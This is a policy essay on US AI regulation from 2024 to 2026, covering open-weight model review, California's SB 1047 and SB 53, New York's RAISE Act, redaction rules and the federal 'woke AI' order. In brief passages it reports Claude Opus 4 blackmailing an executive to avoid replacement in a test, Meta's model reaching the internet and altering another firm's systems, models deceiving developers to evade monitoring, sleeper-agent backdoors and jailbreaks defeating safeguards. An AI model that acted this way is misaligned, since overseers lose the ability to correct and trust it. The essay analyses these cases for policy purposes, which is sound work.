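The bill of materials is the easiest to defend because it could have shown Cursor's customers whose model they were using without giving attackers useful information. The American initiative raises the same concern about misuse as the Action Plan's support for open models. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would likewise promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

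### Review of closed models only

On 4 August 2026, while the chairs were still investigating, White House officials told AI companies which models the government wanted to test under Executive Order 14409 before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan left out open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report based on American coverage, added that the voluntary testing applied only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities.

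Ten days later Zhipu (Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It then published them under a licence that allows almost any use.

CAISI assessed Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September and found that it had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model. In April, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users because it could build sophisticated exploits by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models and finds that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind and that simple techniques usually defeat its safeguards. Anthropic, which published the analysis, competes with Zhipu,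 but CAISI has no such commercial interest.

American companies had faced much tighter control. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix*, Hendrix (2026) told a federal court that export directives in June led to the suspension of public access to leading American models worldwide, and that the government at first let only about 100 organisations use one of them again. The government could thus hold back an American model that its developer could monitor and withdraw, while anyone could download a Chinese model with similar abilities that nobody could withdraw.

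A sensible reason to concentrate on closed models is that they usually reach a dangerous ability first. Delay then gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic used this time to let trusted defenders search critical software with Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

AISI has measured how long open models take to match the hacking abilities of closed ones. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, matched closed models that were four to seven months older, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly placed the model level with a closed American one from February. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and its staff did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller.

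The open models were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that officials should look at what Chinese systems can do as well as how far behind they are, since a model six months behind can still break into a hospital that has not updated its software.

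### Whether to review open weights too

MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that developers should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not they publish its weights. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees that as no reason to test it less rigorously. The argument is stronger because Meta could not withdraw version 1.2 after publishing its weights, as it could with version 1.1.

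Opponents object that review is pointless if users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, which is true but overlooks that the developer of a closed model can respond. Reviewers would do better to test an open model with its safeguards removed, because criminals will use that version, and then judge whether the developer should publish it.

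Enforcement is a harder problem, because a ban might bind only law-abiding Americans while criminals abroad downloaded the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that most users depend on download sites such as Hugging Face or on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Enforcing a ban through these companies would work best for large models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, too many for an ordinary computer. But BitTorrent and foreign data centres would remain, so a ban would hinder amateurs much more than a hostile intelligence service.

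Review could also help Chinese developers by slowing down American ones. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* calls restrictions on open models self-defeating and points out that Americans built their lead in software on open projects such as Linux. MacCarthy would require safety review of every model, foreign or domestic, before it enters the American market, so that American companies aren't put at a disadvantage. That might give Washington leverage in talks with Beijing. But a Chinese developer willing to give up American customers could still publish a model's weights before the review, which would then come too late.

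ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, would rather the government act against conduct such as fraudulent access to American models and chip smuggling. This addresses the complaint that Chinese companies copy American work, but not the danger of a lawfully trained model that can hack into a bank.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which the degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment. The government could, for example, apply the marginal-risk test and review only models more dangerous than the best weights already public. This would spare most American developers, but each new Chinese release would raise the level of danger an American model could reach without review. The White House may already be considering something similar, since Xinhua reports that an exempt open model could still face review if its abilities increase sharply.

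## State laws that require disclosure but allow redaction, 2024 to 2026

While Congress passed no general AI law and the White House relied on voluntary testing, California and New York required developers to publish safety documents. Both states let developers redact passages from the published version to protect trade secrets, national security and a few other interests. Redaction can serve both transparency and security, because the public gets the document without the parts that would help an attacker, but much depends on whether anyone can check what the developer removed.

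### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt was Senate Bill 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which would have required much more than publication. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against sophisticated hackers, make sure it could promptly shut the model down, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure. The bill would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

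The bill would also have required an independent auditor to examine each developer's compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had to publish the protocol and the audit report, with redactions only where "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The state attorney general could have demanded the unredacted text. The maximum fine for a violation that caused harm would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

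In a letter to state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies had the expertise and should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It said that states would compete with the federal government for scarce specialists, and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a little unfair, since the letter objected to state officials enforcing the safety protocols, but it named no duty that OpenAI could not meet.

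Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that the bill relied on standards and tests that did not yet exist, and that it focused on hypothetical harms while neglecting proven ones such as discrimination. She also thought it would discourage companies from publishing model weights, because they might be liable for what others did with them. She expected that nobody would build a product on a model its developer could switch off. Her point about missing tests was a good one. Her point about switching models off was weaker against the bill as passed, which required a shutdown only of copies the developer controlled.

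Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, did not share OpenAI's view. He said the bill addressed dangers to national security "in practical and feasible ways", according to Payment Expert (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected mainly to selecting models for regulation by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" while imposing strict rules on large models even for basic tasks. But he rejected the argument that California had no role in national security, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

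### The case that an immature field can have both

Newsom asked three academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help California find a better approach. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025. It did not endorse any bill, but it offered an argument for disclosure that SB 1047's supporters had mostly lacked.

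The argument uses an idea from economics, the Pareto frontier, where getting more of one good thing means giving up some of another. A company on the frontier between transparency and security could publish more only by making its model less secure. Bommasani and colleagues "strongly believe" that AI companies have not reached this frontier, because the technology and its customs are immature. If so, companies can disclose a good deal more without giving up security.

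For example, a company might say that outside evaluators tested its model before release without saying whether they had two days or two months. Publishing the number of days would help readers judge the result and would give an attacker almost nothing. The report has similar advice for the harder cases:

- General facts about a risk can be public, especially if other models have already demonstrated it.
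- Details of a specific vulnerability should go first to those who can fix it.
- Information that competitors already know can be published at little commercial cost.
- Sensitive commercial information can go to the government alone, if the government can keep it safe.

Companies also produce much of this information for their own use, so publishing it is relatively cheap.

The argument is convincing for the easy disclosures, and it answers the claim that any new duty to disclose must harm security. The evidence for it is weaker than its confident wording suggests, though. The report shows that companies disclose little, but not that they could disclose more without harming security. The argument is also limited because once companies have published everything harmless, any further disclosure involves a trade-off with security. They will reach that point sooner as models become more dangerous.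 The report found that evidence of AI's usefulness for weapons had grown between its draft in March 2025 and the final version in June.

Bommasani and colleagues did not think disclosure was enough. They cited tobacco companies, which had privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while publicly casting doubt on the research. Under the slogan "trust but verify", they recommended independent evaluation and whistleblower protections alongside publication.

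### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly one year after vetoing the first. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

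SB 53 uses the same computing threshold that Newsom had criticised. The threshold matters less here because wrongly covering a model leads to unnecessary paperwork, not a blocked release. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust who counted as a developer. Legislators replaced that power with annual recommendations from the state's technology department, according to the California State Assembly. Unlike the federal testing plan of August 2026, SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models, because making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it.

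A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies, tests for and reduces "catastrophic risk", how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the dangers of using its own models internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. In its report, a large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part.

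Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An attack in which a hacker closely directs the model may therefore fall outside the definition, even if the damage is enormous. The definition also excludes any "lawful activity of the federal government", which works as a small national-security exemption.

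Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- somebody gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

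California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk. This is the closest the law comes to regulating alignment directly. Developers must also report stolen model weights, but only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not require a report. SB 1047 would have covered a theft that increased the risk of critical harm. A government worried about rival states needs to know about the theft itself, because by the time somebody is injured it is too late to respond.

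Developers normally have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Large developers also send the emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

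SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblowers' complaints from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymous, combined information about incidents, leaving out anything that would compromise national security. The public can therefore read companies' plans and summaries of their test results, but only the state learns about individual incidents.

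The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The rules do not protect employees who go to the press. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to retaliation, such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The rules are narrower than SB 1047's, which covered all employees and many contractors, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to other staff.

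Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow one's own framework.

### One paragraph before and after redaction

SB 53 allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect one of the following:

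- the developer's trade secrets
- the developer's cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States
- compliance with federal or state law

The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the removed text for five years. Suppose a large developer's draft report contains this paragraph:

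> We tested whether the model could break into a simulated hospital network without human help. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. Nine of the successful attempts used an unpatched flaw in the Doorkeep login software. Our filter stopped 96% of attack requests but missed those that users spread over several conversations. We scored the attempts with a new method that needs little compute, in which a second model replays each attack from the halfway point. Two of our security staff advised us to delay the release.

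The published version might read:

> We tested whether the model could break into a simulated hospital network without human help. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. In nine of these it used [product name and flaw removed to protect public safety; the supplier is preparing a correction]. Our filter stopped 96% of attack requests but missed [weakness removed to protect public safety and our cybersecurity]. We scored the attempts with a cheap new method [details removed to protect a trade secret]. Two of our security staff advised us to delay the release.

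The first redaction is easy to defend because it follows the logic of coordinated disclosure and could be lifted once hospitals have the correction. The second is also reasonable, although readers can no longer tell whether the weakness is trivial or serious. The third does more damage than it seems to, because readers cannot judge whether 14 out of 20 is reliable without the scoring method. If the developer includes the last sentence, it cannot redact it, because embarrassment is not a permitted ground.

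National security is the hardest ground for redaction to test, because SB 53 does not define the term or require a federal official to agree with the developer. If national security means preventing misuse, the developer could redact the flaw in Doorkeep but probably not the overall result. If it also means staying ahead of rival states, the developer could argue that China could learn what American models can do even from the figure of 14 out of 20. That reading would justify redacting almost any interesting test result.

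A developer may not need to redact at all. The law requires only a summary of the developer's assessments, so the company could write only that it "found and addressed cybersecurity risks" and have no redactions to explain. The ban on misleading statements limits this, but a vague summary is not necessarily misleading.

SB 53 does not give the state a right to see redacted passages on request. The attorney general could presumably obtain them in a lawsuit, which explains why developers must keep them, but would need a reason to sue. An employee who thinks a redaction is improper could provide that reason by reporting it, since an unnecessary redaction breaches the law and the whistleblower rules cover breaches. Under the EU's code of practice, by contrast, the AI Office receives the full report.

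### New York's version, and a register of auditors

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

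The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53, including its thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and redaction clause. It differs mainly in supervision. A new office in the state's financial regulator, funded by large developers, will administer the act, and developers must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days allowed by SB 53. Large developers must also register and identify their main owners.

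| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State's right to read redacted passages | Attorney general, on request | None stated | None stated |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees and many contractors | Employees who manage critical safety risks | No section on it |
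| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The rewrite of New York's bill removed a useful check, which would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland-security division ask for the unredacted document. The new office can make rules, so it may be able to restore something similar. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that these rules could include additional reporting or publication requirements. California's emergency office has no general power to make rules. But the Trump administration wants federal law to override state rules of this kind, so New York's office may not have long to use its power.

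California added two more laws on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) calls these the first standards of their kind in the country.

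The register addresses a weakness in SB 53. The law requires a large developer to describe how far outsiders took part in its risk assessments, but a developer that involved none can simply say so. If outsiders did take part, readers had no official way to tell an independent expert from a consultant friendly to the developer. An auditor can also judge whether a redaction is justified without publishing the secret, but only if the developer shows the auditor the removed passages.

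### The trade-secret objection

Hattingh (2025) argued in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, that redaction could defeat the purpose of the state bills. Information generally counts as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and it has commercial value because it is secret. That can include a training technique, a list of failed experiments, or the fact that a model has a certain ability. A company might therefore lawfully redact information that readers need to judge a danger. In Hattingh's example, a developer may remove the whole description of an efficient new testing procedure because competitors could copy it if they knew its basic idea.

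A company can also claim trade secrecy for information it just doesn't want to disclose. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody sues over it, so a claim that nobody challenges in court stands.

Hattingh proposed two changes. The first would bar companies from citing trade secrets to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. The second would have companies send their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side. Federal law on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already allow challenges to secrecy claims. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act contain neither change.

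One objection to Hattingh's exception is that it would burden companies and expose their most valuable work. He replies that it would apply only where a company had no other way to inform the public, and that companies would still choose what to put in their documents and how to phrase it. This reassures companies but weakens the proposal, because a company that can choose its own wording can often leave the secret out from the start. Kolt and colleagues' concern about deterring tests also applies, because companies would have less reason to invent a clever testing method if publishing it meant giving it to competitors.

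A constitutional objection is more serious. Trade secrets are property, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking property without compensation. In the leading case, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides. The Supreme Court held that publishing the data would be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it under a promise of secrecy, but not if Monsanto had submitted it after a change in the law removed that promise. The test was whether Monsanto had based its investments on a reasonable expectation that the data would stay secret.

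Hattingh uses this case to argue for acting early. If states begin by protecting every trade secret, companies may later claim that they invested in reliance on that protection. In 2002 a federal appeals court accepted a similar claim from the tobacco company Philip Morris, even though the company had received no explicit promise, because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. SB 53 may already have begun to lead AI companies to expect such protection, although a company that knows legislators are reviewing the rules every year would find it harder to call that expectation reasonable.

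Bommasani and colleagues partly answer the whole objection by proposing to send sensitive commercial information to the government and publish only the rest. This would protect competition and still let somebody check the information. But SB 53 does not require redacted passages to be sent to the government, so this answer supports Hattingh's second proposal more than it supports the law.

His first proposal does not address the other grounds for redaction. A company that could no longer call its testing method a trade secret might instead claim that publishing it would help China. A state attorney general can assess a claim about commercial value with an economist's help, but would struggle to assess one about foreign intelligence. OpenAI's argument for federal expertise was not a strong reason to reject SB 1047 as a whole, but it is much stronger on this question.

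### Scores and early compliance

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of disclosure. It scores developers' public information against 100 indicators, worth one point each, on subjects from training data to effects on society. The researchers collected the information themselves in 2023, for the first edition, and asked developers to submit reports in 2024, for the second. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, both scored 14.

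The index shows how much companies had not disclosed just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The fall in scores does not prove that companies became more secretive, since the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true.

The average scores by subject that Bommasani and colleagues report for 2024 show where the state laws might help. Developers scored 47% on risks and 31% on measures to reduce them, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish something about both. They scored only 15% on the effects of their models after release, such as who uses them and for what. SB 53 adds little public information about these effects, because its incident reports are confidential and cover only extreme events. A separate 2024 California law requires developers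 to publish information about training data, on which they averaged 34%.

The first public dispute over compliance came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, though it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The group could make the accusation because OpenAI had published both its framework and its report on the model. But the dispute also shows how much a developer gains from writing its own rules, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a rule when the wording is ambiguous.

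Nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison for redactions, because it requires the removed text. Official information about incidents will also be limited. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later, and neither will name the companies involved.

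## Alignment becomes a dispute over political values, 2025

While California and New York were drafting laws about catastrophic risk, federal officials were talking less about safety and more about competition, security and political bias. On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179. The order required agencies to review their actions under the old policy and to suspend or rescind any that obstructed the new one. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, White House budget director Vought (2025) summarised the order's aims as "global AI dominance" and responsible innovation. The order also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". This phrase concerned the values a model should follow rather than its capabilities, which Biden's reporting duty had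 covered.

### The Paris statement

Governments held AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, both mainly about safety. The next, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. It covers trust and safety in one short paragraph, and an opening note limits the text to civil uses of AI. Nearly 60 countries, including China, signed it.

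Britain and the United States did not sign the statement, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. A British minister, Twycross (2025), wrote that the government agreed with much of it but wanted more practical detail on global governance and more on "harder questions around national security".

The American government gave no reasons. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British defence think tank, mentions wide speculation that the language on diversity and inclusion had deterred it. Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. He also insisted that AI stay "free from ideological bias", Deseret News (2025) reported, and DW quotes his warning that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states meant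 "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Vance mainly treated security as staying ahead of rival states. The British explanations left the dangers unspecified.

### Two institutes change their names

On 14 February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change, which was mostly true. The institute had tested from the start whether models could help people with weapons and cyberattacks, and it still does. It gained a team, run jointly with the interior ministry, to study the use of AI in crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. The institute continued its alignment research, and in July it and several partners launched a £15 million fund for such research.

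The American institute changed more. In March 2025 Wired reported that the institute had dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its new agreement with outside research partners and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers but was now to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to examine foreign models for backdoors and covert influence, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Defending American companies abroad will make it harder for CAISI to look impartial when it tests their models.

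In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The old institute could have run the same test, but the choice of a Chinese company reflected the new priorities.

### Winning as a defence of democratic values

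Politicians of both parties came to argue that American leadership in AI was a way to protect democratic values. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a hearing held on 25 June by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sets out this argument unusually fully. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said the question was whether "freedom or digital tyranny" would shape the future. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that AI systems reflect the societies that build them, so systems from authoritarian states will carry authoritarian values whatever their engineers want. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, added that China exports those values with its technology. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, had warned in a newspaper article that "someone else will set the moral guardrails" if America fell behind.

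Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, presented a test in which his staff had asked Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek's model for a blog post promoting anorexia. Claude refused and DeepSeek's model wrote it. One prompt is weak evidence, but CAISI's later results were consistent with it.

Clark testified that winning the race was "necessary, but not sufficient". He described an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 played an office assistant and learned that the executive about to replace it was having an affair. In some runs, it tried to blackmail him. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in such tests. Building a model in a democracy may influence which values its developer tries to teach it, but doesn't guarantee that the model learns them.

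Dusty Johnson, a Republican, objected that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values". Clark answered that airbags and seat belts had enlarged the market for cars. American carmakers resisted airbag rules for years, however, which weakens the comparison. Mahnken agreed with Johnson that too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down, and this worried him more than going too fast.

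Clark estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check an outside model for a "sleeper agent", a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or phrase. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 trailed closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, so a month is between a seventh and a quarter of that gap. A government might accept that delay to check for one serious danger, but not for many checks done one after another.

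Krishnamoorthi wanted no AI, American or Chinese, to reach the public "until we know it is safe". Congress could impose that on American developers but not on Chinese ones. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, proposed a way to ease the conflict. He described two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage, and one of "humanity against time" to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Winning the race with China would not prepare humanity for superintelligence. But that race depends on the gap between the two countries, so America could slow China down by restricting its supply of chips and use the time for testing. This is a better answer than Clark's, though it depends on export controls that smugglers evade. Beall cited an estimate that they had brought 100,000 advanced chips into China in the previous year.

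Politicians also use the race argument to justify very different policies. In Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, Republicans use it to argue for less regulation and more coal, and Democrats use it to argue against selling chips to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, calls the framing "incomplete" and says each policy needs to stand on its own merits.

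### What the AI Action Plan kept

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, adopted the race argument but kept much of the research previously called safety work. It proposed that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, resistance to attack, and control, meaning ways to keep a system within limits even if it behaves badly. It also proposed a competition in which academics would look for security flaws and other weaknesses in AI systems.

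On evaluation, it recommended guidelines to help agencies test the systems they use, better measurement methods, and regular meetings between agencies and researchers. It also called for CAISI to work with developers to examine their frontier models for national-security risks, and to look for backdoors in foreign models. It recommended reporting AI incidents on the grounds that the "ability to learn from vulnerabilities is critical for secure systems" (quoted in Hickok, 2026, *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*).

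None of these recommendations obliged a company to submit a model for testing. The plan justified the research largely on grounds of defence and national security, which give the government a reason to learn the results but not necessarily to publish them.

The plan was more combative about values. It recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the Commerce Department's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. It also said the government should contract only with developers whose models were objective and free from "top-down ideological bias".

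### The order on political neutrality

Trump signed an order to that effect on the same day. He said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Another would not celebrate the achievements of white people but would celebrate those of people of other races.

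The order lets agencies buy only large language models that developers have built according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

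Under the last exception, a vendor can comply by being open about a model's ideological judgments, for example by disclosing its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it before the user types anything. The order thus allows transparency to partly substitute for neutrality. This is sensible because an agency can read a system prompt much more easily than it can prove that a model is neutral.

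The budget office issued its instructions on 11 December 2025. Under Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, an agency that wants to buy a language model must ask the vendor for:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or other guides for users
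- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency may ask for more if the planned use warrants it, including system prompts, content filters, and the results and methods of bias tests. It may also ask what training took place abroad and how the vendor changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. A vendor would then have to disclose changes made to comply with China's rules on socialist values or the EU's AI Act. Under the guidance, agencies should avoid demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable. The guidance makes vendors more transparent to the agencies buying their models, but it does not require anyone to publish these documents.

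If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

National-security systems are exempt, although the guidance encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The Pentagon's ordinary office systems are covered. A chatbot that answers soldiers' questions about pay must therefore meet the standard, but a model that drafts intelligence assessments need not, even though a hidden slant in an assessment could do far more damage. Trump's June 2026 memorandum for the security agencies partly closed this gap by forbidding them to use AI for ideological bias.

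### Whether the neutrality rule is neutral

The strongest case for the rule is that a government paying for a language model can reasonably ask what the developer has told it to favour. Civil servants use these models to summarise reports and help deliver benefits, and they cannot see those instructions themselves. Under the order, the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models on the private market, so a company can still sell the public a chatbot with any politics it likes. China's rules, by contrast, govern what public chatbots may say. The difference is smaller if a developer trains one model for everyone, because the government's terms may then influence the public version. Developers may do this because retraining a model for one customer costs much more than changing its system prompt.

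Critics reply that the order is itself political. It counts incorporating concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, which it calls an "existential threat to reliable AI". Scholars disagree about how well the evidence supports these concepts. A model that set out the evidence fairly would satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but an official might still object that it had incorporated the concepts. The order's examples also all concern one side's politics. The budget office may have seen the problem, since its version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI".

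Hickok, of the campaign group Center for AI and Digital Policy, supports the aim of unbiased government AI but thinks the guidance is too weak. It lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires changes to existing contracts only where practicable. In March 2026 she wrote that the administration kept expanding its use of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. Her group and others had warned that Grok had repeated claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. Her evidence shows that the government had not enforced the rule, which is different from enforcing it against only one side. If officials later punish a left-leaning model while keeping Grok, they will find it much harder to answer the charge of partisanship.

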